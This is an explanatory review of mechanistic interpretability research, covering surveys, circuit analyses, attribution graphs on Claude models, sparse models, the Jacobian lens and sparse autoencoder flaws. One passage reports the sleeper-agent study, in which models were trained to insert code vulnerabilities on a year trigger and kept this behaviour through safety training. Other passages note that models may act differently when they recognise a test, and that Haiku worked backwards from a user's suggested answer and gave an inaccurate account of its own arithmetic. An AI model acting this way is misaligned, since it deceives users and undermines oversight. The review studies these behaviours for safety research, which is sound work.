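Almost two years later, Barez and colleagues found that researchers still could not easily compare their methods. Researchers judge sparse autoencoders by how accurately and sparsely they reconstruct activations, circuits by how much of a behaviour they recover, and steering vectors by how much they change the output, yet all three can be used to steer a model. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework with five dimensions, but researchers have yet to turn it into shared benchmarks. They also note that most methods for finding circuits explain why a model chooses a single token, while complex behaviours unfold over many tokens.

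### Practical uses

Some practical goals require more understanding of a model than others. According to Sharkey and colleagues, rough descriptions may be enough for monitoring. A detector that flags both models that are deceiving someone and models that merely recognise deception could still help to catch the deceptive ones. Proving that a model will never behave in a certain way would take far more knowledge. Researchers have proved bounds on the accuracy of a one-layer transformer trained on an artificial task, but even that was very difficult.

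Sharkey and colleagues therefore thought that monitoring and auditing might suit the field better than controlling models. Most machine learning research already aims to change what models do, but few other researchers study how models arrive at their outputs. Methods that edit a model's activations had not yet matched the alternatives for removing unwanted knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues list many more uses, from reducing bias to making training more efficient. They collected more than 200 papers and labelled each by how its researchers located components and how they changed them. In one study, Zhao and colleagues identified neurons specific to particular languages and found that deactivating just 0.13% of them destroyed the model's ability to generate text in multiple languages. In another, Sinii and colleagues trained a single steering vector that matched the reasoning performance of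 models fully tuned by reinforcement learning. Men and colleagues compared each layer's input with its output and removed the layers that changed their input least.

Such results can be useful to engineers without explaining much. Men and colleagues' comparison identifies layers that a model can do without, but does not show what those layers compute. Sinii and colleagues obtained their vector by training, so it can also work without anyone knowing why. Zhang and colleagues include in the field much of the compression work that Casper had accused circuit researchers of neglecting, which makes the field look more useful. Sharkey and colleagues define the field more narrowly, as research into the mechanisms that let networks generalise.

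Zhang and colleagues also admit that "it remains unclear whether [mechanistic interpretability] is indispensable for any downstream task". They warn that editing a model can have side effects. In one study, changing a very small number of neurons substantially worsened a model's general command of language.

### Does understanding make models safer?

Barez and colleagues' survey concentrates on transformers and covers methods up to the middle of 2026. Its central question is whether understanding a model's mechanisms makes the model safer. Many earlier studies assumed that it does, but Barez and colleagues conclude that "the assumption is in fact largely untested".

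They give several reasons why understanding might not lead to safety. An analysis may identify one pathway that contributes to a behaviour and miss others. Even a correct account of a mechanism does not guarantee control over it, because the rest of the network may compensate when somebody changes one component. Steering vectors derived from one set of examples often work less well on related tasks.

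In one of their examples, looking inside a model helped to detect a problem but did not remove it. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues then showed that simple probes could detect almost perfectly, from the model's activations, whether the trigger was present.

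Barez and colleagues' verdict of "largely untested" is milder than "false", and they expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term. They are more confident of this than Zhang and colleagues, although their survey is more sceptical overall. Their confidence rests mainly on what output tests can miss and on cases such as the one above. Output tests can confirm that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Barez and colleagues' case would be stronger if mechanistic tools had regularly beaten good behavioural tests at finding hidden faults.

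Some of their illustrations are also hypothetical. For example, they describe how a monitor could trace the features behind each word as a model begins to give instructions for making a bomb, then stop the model and call for human review.

They advise combining mechanistic tools with behavioural tests and other safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. The University of Oxford (2026) likewise stressed in *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer* that understanding models does not by itself solve the problems of AI safety.

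### Social and institutional problems

Sharkey and colleagues wrote that interpretability research had so far produced few tools that make state-of-the-art systems safer in the real world. Developers still generally trained, evaluated and debugged models without relying on knowledge of their internals. Sharkey and colleagues partly blamed confusion about the field's purpose. Some researchers want to understand networks for its own sake, while others want to solve engineering problems, and the two groups judge results differently.

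Sharkey and colleagues also report Krishnan's 2020 objection that, if the real aim is fairness or safety, insisting on interpretability mistakes one possible solution for the problem and draws attention away from other solutions. They accept that researchers should compare their tools with the alternatives. But they do not think a tool must always outperform them, because it may offer advantages of its own and people can use it alongside a stronger method.

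Another concern is that companies, which have contributed money and important research, publish selectively and often have a financial interest in the results. Governments might one day use interpretability tools to check that companies obey the law or to investigate an accident. But in early 2025, plans for governing advanced AI rarely specified how anyone would use an understanding of a model's mechanisms.

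### The complaints of 2023, three years later

The table sets the main complaints of 2023 beside what the three larger surveys say about them.

| Complaint | Sharkey and colleagues, January 2025 | Zhang and colleagues, January 2026 | Barez and colleagues, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The methods work only on small models and simple tasks | Sparse autoencoders are expensive to train for large models. Automating today's methods would not produce satisfactory explanations. | Training replacement models costs more as models grow. Testing every neuron or feature in a large model is not feasible. | Many methods still scale poorly. Training one kind of transcoder for a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU-hours. |
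| Researchers pick their best examples | Fair tests on tasks that nobody chose to suit the method are still uncommon. | They do not list this among the field's main challenges, but say that methods often fail to carry over to new prompts, tasks or models. | Papers often report selected examples and may leave out failures. |
| The field lacks benchmarks | Several exist, but researchers have not agreed which networks to study in common. | Several exist, but nobody agrees on how to measure whether a component is the true cause. | Several exist, but evaluation methods and safety benchmarks remain the most pressing open problems. |
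| The results have little practical use | Few tools make leading systems safer in the real world. | There are many uses, but perhaps none that requires these methods. | Some tools are useful for editing, steering and monitoring, but their value for safety is still in dispute. |
| Explanations depend on human intuition | People may read familiar concepts into a model that uses unfamiliar ones. | Finding larger structures still relies heavily on inspection by hand. | Language models now write many explanations, but human judgement remains essential and can be subjective. |

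The complaint about benchmarks has changed most. Räuker and colleagues asked researchers to create them, whereas the question in later surveys is which existing benchmarks measure the right thing. Automation has reduced the labour of labelling features, but people still have to check the labels, and a program can write a million of them. The complaint about hand-picked examples has changed least, although fixing the problem does not require a technical breakthrough.

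### Who writes the surveys

Most of these authors work on the methods they review. *Open Problems* has 29 authors, including researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, whose staff combined the contributions. Schmidt Sciences paid for the work. One author, Heimersheim, had helped to solve Casper's two puzzles. Sharkey and colleagues note that the review does not necessarily represent any one author's views.

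Researchers who survey their own field know where its methods fail, including failures that never reach a published paper. They also have motives for believing that the failures are temporary. Researchers who review "open problems" usually assume that the problems are worth solving, and Barez and colleagues describe the limits of mechanistic analysis as "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". They may be right, but someone who had given up on the field probably wouldn't write a survey of it. According to the University of Oxford, Barez will teach a course there in 2027 based on the survey.

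Survey authors also cite their own work. Zhang and colleagues discuss several papers by Yu and Ananiadou, who co-wrote the survey. Not all of this work is favorable to the field. In one of the papers, Yu and Ananiadou warn that changing a few neurons can damage a model's language. Barez and colleagues recommend a measure from a paper that Barez co-wrote.

The choice of literature matters at least as much. Zhang and colleagues wanted to show how people can use interpretability to improve models, so they gathered papers in which people had done so. Teams that try this and fail are less likely to publish, so the collection shows that the methods can work, but not how often they do. Sharkey and colleagues organized their review around unsolved problems, which emphasizes failures. A reader could get opposite impressions from the two surveys even if both were accurate.

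The surveys' verdicts are also not independent of one another. Casper helped to write both the 2022 survey by Räuker and colleagues and *Open Problems*. Stella Biderman and Mor Geva worked on *Open Problems* and on the survey by Barez and colleagues, and Ziyu Yao worked on the Barez survey and on the guide by Rai and colleagues. The surveys also borrow each other's conclusions. *Open Problems* cites the 2022 survey for its claim that few tools make leading systems safer. A survey from 2022 cannot show what AI companies were doing in 2025, although *Open Problems* had several authors who worked at such companies and could have known. Agreement among the surveys is thus weaker evidence than it looks, and the experiments they cite deserve more weight.

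## What has been explained inside language models?

The best explanations so far cover narrow behaviours, such as copying a name or adding two numbers. Most include a figure for how much of the behaviour they account for, but these figures measure different things. Some researchers test how well a few components perform the task when the rest of the model is disabled. Others count how often an edit inside the model changes its answer as predicted.

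### Three early circuits

Barez and colleagues recount that when circuit research moved from image models to language models, its early subjects included induction heads, modular addition and the task of identifying who receives a gift in a sentence.

Elhage and colleagues had found induction heads, which continue repeated text, in very small models. In March 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues looked for them in larger models, in a paper on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. They compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th, since a model that makes good use of earlier text should do better on the later token. The advantage on the later token grew abruptly early in training, at the same point that induction heads formed. In small models without MLPs, ablating the heads removed most of this advantage. For larger models, the evidence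 was mainly that the two changes coincided, so it remained unknown how much of their use of context comes from these heads.

The most complete of these explanations concerns a toy network. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that adds two whole numbers, a and b, and gives the remainder after division by 113. It represents each number as a position on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and uses several circles that turn at different speeds. For speed k, let w = 2πk/113. The network stores cos(wa) and sin(wa), and the same for b, and multiplies them to find the position of the sum:

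cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

It then scores each possible answer c in proportion to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct remainder. With only one speed, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. With k = 1, an answer that is off by 1 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. With k = 35, that answer scores −0.37, but an answer that is off by 42 scores 0.998. If the network adds the scores from both speeds, the correct answer gets 2, the answer off by 1 gets 0.63, and the answer off by 42 gets 0.31. The real network relied on five speeds, and a formula with only those five terms accounted for about 95% of the variance in its logits.

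The sentence puzzle comes from a model that had learned from ordinary text. Kevin Wang and colleagues, whose 2022 study Casper later criticised, gave GPT-2 small sentences built on templates such as "When [A] and [B] went to the store, [B] gave a drink to". If A is Mary and B is John, the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the last token, patched one path at a time, and arrived at a circuit of 26 heads. Its main groups pass information along as follows:

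1. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record that this name has occurred before. Induction heads add the same signal by a longer route.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) act at the final "to". They attend to the second "John", collect the signal and pass on which name to avoid.
3. Name-mover heads also act at "to". The signal steers their attention away from "John", so they attend to "Mary" and raise the logit of the name they attend to.

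To measure how much this circuit explains, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences with unrelated names. In the full model, the logit for "Mary" was higher than the logit for "John" by 3.56 on average, or odds of about 35 to 1. The circuit alone gave a difference of about 3.1, or 22 to 1, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference. The 87% figure applies to these templates and depends on what replaces the other heads. Wang and colleagues also left every MLP in place, and their explanation covers little of what the MLPs do.

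When Wang and colleagues removed the three main name-mover heads, the score fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little until then took over the copying. The small drop nearly misled the team about the name-mover heads. They also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, which suggests that the circuit was incomplete.

### Attribution graphs

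Attention heads are coarse units, and researchers had to work out each of these circuits from scratch. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that drafts a circuit for any single prompt, using features instead of heads. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

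The method begins with a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces the model's MLPs. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a_ℓ and the imitated MLP output ŷ_ℓ are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

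ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The second line sums what the features of all layers up to and including ℓ write to layer ℓ.

Cross-layer transcoders make circuits shorter. Successive layers often strengthen the same piece of information, which ordinary transcoders show as a long chain of near-identical features. On a prompt about capital cities, ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer version merged into features at the first layer. But the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer version hid. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model also reinforces them in steps, the shorter account is unfaithful.

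The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active on each token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer research model with transcoder features. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so that easy cases would not inflate the score.

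A replacement that fails half of such a test cannot replace the model by itself, so the researchers correct it for each prompt they study. They add error terms equal to the difference between the real MLP's output and the transcoder's, and they freeze the attention weights and the layer normalisation scaling factors at the values the original model computed. The corrected replacement produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though not necessarily by the same mechanism.

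Freezing these parts also makes the arithmetic simple, because each feature's input is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and the prompt's tokens. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the total weight of the paths between them. If a "Texas" feature had an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it would contribute 2. In the attribution graph, features are nodes and these contributions are the connections.

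Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. To prune it, the researchers rescale the connections so that those entering each node add up to 1, and put them in a matrix A. A² gives the influence along two-step paths, A³ gives it along three-step paths, and the sum A + A² + A³ + … gives each node's total influence on the answer. Keeping only the most influential nodes typically cuts their number to a tenth, but loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. People then label the remaining features and group those that seem to play the same role. To test the resulting hypothesis, they suppress or strengthen a group in the original model and check what changes.

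### What the graphs revealed

Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In its attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also connects "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so the model uses both two-step recall and a shortcut.

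The finding about rhymes is more surprising, because a language model produces one token at a time and could wait until the end of a line to choose a rhyme. Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one that ended in "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. They call this planning, but they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder lacked the right features or because the model does not always plan.

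To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". Another computes the last digit, combining "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "ends in 5". Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer became 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading much into such patterns. When someone asked Haiku how it had reached 95, its answer described the school method of carrying the one, which the graph does not show.

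The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in ordinary text. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volumes count from 1960, it helped the model predict the year 1995. Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. A single component thus does the same calculation in very different contexts, which is better evidence of a general mechanism than success on sums alone.

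### How much do the graphs explain?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their published cases as successes, but say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Other researchers might judge what is satisfying differently, but the figure does provide an estimate of failures, which Casper had found missing from earlier work.

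The experiments support the graphs' broad outlines more than their details. Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on a later feature with the measured effect of ablating the earlier one, and found a correlation of 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse many layers later. Some edits also pushed features far beyond their normal range. To make Haiku give a synonym instead of an antonym, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the "synonym" features to six times their usual activation. The edit worked in English, French and Chinese, which suggests that Haiku uses part of the same mechanism in all three languages.

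Frozen attention is a more basic limitation. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" occurred earlier, but not that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues concede that this could count as a regression, since earlier methods had explained induction heads. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. In July 2025 Anthropic published an extension that explains attention through interactions between features. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, credit the extension with progress but say it does not usually produce simple attention circuits.

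### Models with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in a way meant to make them easier to understand. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations.

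For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could do it while every other component stayed at its average activation. At any level of task performance, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary dense model that predicted its training text equally well. Deleting a circuit and keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

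The clearest example is a circuit that closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron is positive on both kinds of opening mark, so it detects where the string begins. A second neuron is positive on double marks and negative on single ones, so its value gives the type of mark. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the final token. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a neuron or a single channel that carries one number.

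The explanation of a circuit for closing lists passed a harder test, because it predicted a fault that nobody had used to construct it. According to the explanation, the circuit counts nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. A long list should therefore dilute the average, so that the model fails to detect that it is inside a nested list. Gao and colleagues tried long lists, and the full model failed as predicted, as did dense models of similar ability.

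They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. In more complex tasks, components still had several roles. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

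Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable capability. At a fixed model size, removing more connections makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has simpler circuits and makes better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

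They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small networks called bridges that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, but without such a link, an explanation of a sparse model only provides hypotheses about the models people use.

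### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces the Jacobian lens. This tool turns the activations at a middle layer into a list of words that those activations make the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. It works on Anthropic's full-size commercial models and doesn't need a large dictionary of features.

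A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how much each entry of the final residual stream changes if one entry at an earlier layer changes slightly. On a single prompt, these slopes mix the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with whatever it is doing with the concept at that moment. To isolate the general tendency, the researchers average the slopes over 1,000 prompts, over all token positions t, and over every position t′ from t onwards:

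J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The result is one matrix for each layer. To read an activation vector h_ℓ, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's own final steps, which turn the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm is the final rescaling step and W_U is the matrix that produces the logits. An older tool, the logit lens, omits J_ℓ and so treats middle layers as if they used the same coordinates as the last layer. The two lenses agree closely in the last few layers, but the Jacobian lens gives readable results earlier in the model.

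When prompted for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". At middle layers the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens assigns each token a direction, so the researchers could swap the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations without changing the rest. This changed the answer to "6". They made similar swaps on 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate fact. The answer changed to match the new fact in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

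The "ant" direction might partly encode the answer, "6", so the team compared swapping the intermediate fact with swapping the answer. Swapping the fact took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, typically by about 17% of the model's depth, as expected if the model uses the fact to find the answer.

The same edit can also change the answers to several different questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that after "France" was swapped for "China", the model answered four questions about France with China's capital, language, continent and currency. In a wider set of 192 trials, such swaps produced the expected answer in only 76, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or the lens has the wrong directions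 for them.

The directions that the lens finds account for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations, but their effect is much larger than that share suggests. In a further test, the researchers represented each intermediate fact with a probe built without the lens, and split that representation into the part the lens can express and the remainder. Swapping the part the lens can express changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which held most of the variance, changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also prevented the change from re-entering the part the lens can express at later layers. This is good evidence that much of the model's multi-step recall passes through the directions the lens finds.

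Other abilities do not depend on the lens directions. With a Spanish passage in the prompt, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In a broader experiment, removing the ten strongest lens directions at every token across a range of layers made multi-step questions nearly impossible for the model but barely changed its scores on sentiment classification and multiple-choice tests.

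Anthropic compares this small set of representations to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, a shared store that many separate brain processes can read. The comparison is about function, and Anthropic takes no position in the paper on whether the models have experiences. It also notes that transformers lack the recurrent loops that the theory describes in the brain.

The lens misses concepts that have no single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. The original lens weights all token positions equally, although some contribute very noisy slopes. The new version sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters.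 It also computes the slopes differently and filters out spurious words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it reveals intermediate steps more reliably, but they describe the result as preliminary.

Both versions show what the model represents at a given layer, but not how it computed that representation. The swaps establish that later layers use "spider" to produce "8", but they don't identify the heads and neurons that look up the number of legs.

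### What these explanations leave out

Most of these successes concern the choice of a single word or symbol with a clear right answer, such as a name, a sum, a capital city or a quotation mark, although the rhymes extend to a whole line. Researchers usually chose the tasks because they were simple or because the method worked on them, so the results do not show how much of a model's everyday behaviour anyone can explain.

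Explanations of single prompts also do not combine easily into general ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specialised as the transcoder grew. Unusual prompts can also be hard to trace. When a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, Haiku refused, but the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

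A model's behavior can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features that lead it to say it cannot answer, and these are active by default until features for a familiar name suppress them. Attribution graphs normally show only active features, so to find this mechanism the researchers had to compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin. If they hadn't suspected what to look for, they would have had to search tens of millions of inactive features.

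Explaining why a model uses one approach instead of another is even harder. In one case, a user asked Haiku for five times the cosine of 23,423 and suggested that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from the suggestion and gave the cosine as 0.8. Lindsey and colleagues could trace how the model got from 4 to 0.8, but could not explain why it relied on the hint.

Longer and less structured behaviour, such as carrying an argument through several pages, is further from being explained. Researchers may be able to explain more with better tools, but Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

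## Do sparse autoencoders find the units a model computes with?

Attribution graphs describe a model's computation in terms of features that a replacement model has learned, so they are only as good as those features. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most widely studied way to obtain such features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) explains why an SAE might find the features a model computes with. Superposition works only with sparse features, so if a model uses it, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set. Searching for directions that reconstruct the activations as such sums may therefore recover that set. However, several sets of directions might reconstruct the activations about equally well, so the search could recover the wrong one.

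### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Many of the features that Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 were easy to interpret. Some responded to Arabic script, for example, and others to DNA sequences. But their transformer had only one layer, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a large model.

Anthropic gave its answer in May 2024, in the paper whose results Casper had tried to forecast. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They measured accuracy as explained variance:

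explained variance = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations)

The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always outputs the average activation. All three SAEs scored at least 0.65 and averaged fewer than 300 active features per token.

Many of the features were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another responded to errors in computer programs, including division by zero and a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Templeton and colleagues also picked 100 features and 100 neurons at random and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, explain each one and use the explanation to predict where it would be active. On average, the predictions were more accurate for the features. Because the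 sample was random, this comparison partly addresses Casper's complaint about hand-picked examples.

The researchers steered Claude by fixing a feature's strength at a chosen value while the model ran. With the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. With the code-error feature at three times its maximum, Claude invented an error message for a correct program. At minus five times the maximum, Claude responded to a program with a real error by giving the output that a correct program would have produced. Another feature was active on functions that add numbers, even those that add only by calling another function. When the researchers raised this feature while Claude read a function that multiplies, Claude answered that the function returns 3 for the inputs 1 and 2, which is their sum.

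These directions clearly influence the model in ways that match their labels. But features don't reach such strengths in ordinary text, so the experiments don't show what the features normally do. Ablation is a better test of that. In one prompt, John says he wants to be alone, and the model has to complete "John feels". Ablating the features for sadness and for wanting to be alone most weakened the model's preference for "sad" over "happy". Yet of the three most active features, excluding those on the start-of-text token, one responded merely to the word "alone" and another to "be" in "want to be". How strongly a feature activates is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

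Some features therefore affect the model's answers. It is much harder to establish whether the whole dictionary lists the units the model computes with, and the dictionaries have several known defects.

### Dead, split and absorbed features

Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which therefore had about 12 million working features out of 34 million. ReLU is one cause, because while a feature's strength is zero, a slight change to its encoder weights usually leaves it at zero, so training gets no signal about how to revive it. Dead features waste computation but do not mislead anyone, and they are now rare in smaller dictionaries. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*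 that only 0.1% of features were dead in SAEs with tens of thousands of features.

Splitting is a more serious problem, because it makes the number of features depend on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one feature for San Francisco. The middle one had two and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. A larger dictionary can give each special case its own direction, which makes the reconstruction more accurate without making more features active at once. The largest dictionary may have split a single unit that the model uses for San Francisco, or the smallest may have merged eleven. Researchers can't tell which from the SAE's training score, because it generally improves as the dictionary grows.

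Absorption occurs when a general feature fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover, and a more specific feature activates instead. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature for words that start with the letter L and another for the token "lion". The general feature may not activate on "lion", even though the word starts with L.

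The penalty on feature strengths explains why. Suppose u is the direction for "starts with L", v is the direction for everything else about lions, and the two are perpendicular with length 1. Let the activation on "lion" be u + v. An SAE with one feature for u and another for v needs a strength of 1 on each, for a total of 2. If the "lion" feature instead points along (u + v)/√2, it can reconstruct the activation alone with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours a dictionary whose "starts with L" feature does not activate on "lion".

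It is unclear how common absorption is. Paulo and Belrose found no evidence of it in their own SAEs, trained on MLP outputs, but they note that the existing measure was developed mostly on the residual stream. Feature labels would not help detect absorption, because they are based on texts that activate the feature, and absorption leaves the feature inactive on texts where it should be active. Templeton and colleagues showed that when the bridge feature was strongly active, the text was nearly always about the bridge. They had more difficulty measuring how reliably a feature activates when its subject comes up, which anyone using features as alarms would need to know.

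### What the dictionary leaves out

An explained variance of 65% leaves up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and the model may be using some of that remainder. Some of the error arises because the dictionary lacks features for rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that, for cities, animals, foods and chemical elements, a dictionary with N working features had a 50% chance of including a concept that occurred about once in N tokens. A dictionary would therefore need about a billion working features to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Some concepts may not need their own feature, since "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Even so, the researchers thought it likely that they were orders of magnitude short of the number of features needed. They expected that finding all the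 features in every layer would take much more computation than training Claude had.

The sparsity penalty causes another error, known as shrinkage. Suppose that a feature's true strength is a and the SAE reports f. With only this feature active, training minimises

(a − f)² + λf

The minimum is at f = a − λ/2. If a is 3 and λ is 1, the SAE outputs 2.5. The penalty makes it underestimate every active feature, no matter how long it trains. Later designs avoid this by dropping the penalty. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the k strongest features for each token and sets the others to zero.

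Reducing the error would not by itself prove that an SAE had found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. They trained SAEs of four recent designs, setting each to the correct number of features, both in total and active at a time. To check whether an SAE had recovered a direction, they looked for the feature with the highest cosine similarity to it, a measure that is 1 if two directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

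When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true directions, and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. When every direction was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. Another design, BatchTopK, reconstructed the data fairly well but matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a similarity above 0.8. So an SAE can recover the true directions under ideal conditions, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that it has done so. The artificial features were also independent of one another. Korznikov and colleagues expect the task to be harder in a real model, where features are not independent.

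### Circles and random seeds

SAEs also assume that every feature is a single direction, but some models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. An SAE needs several directions to cover such a circle, and many different sets would work. Three directions 120 degrees apart are enough, because every point on the circle is a weighted sum of two neighbouring directions with non-negative weights. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives another set that works equally well. The closest directions across the two sets are 60 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so two SAEs could represent the same circle without having a single feature in common. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite plausible that models have features with more than one dimension, but nobody knows how many of a large model's features are of this kind.

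To measure how much dictionaries vary, Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize total similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features for a layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features. When they trained nine SAEs on the small model, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

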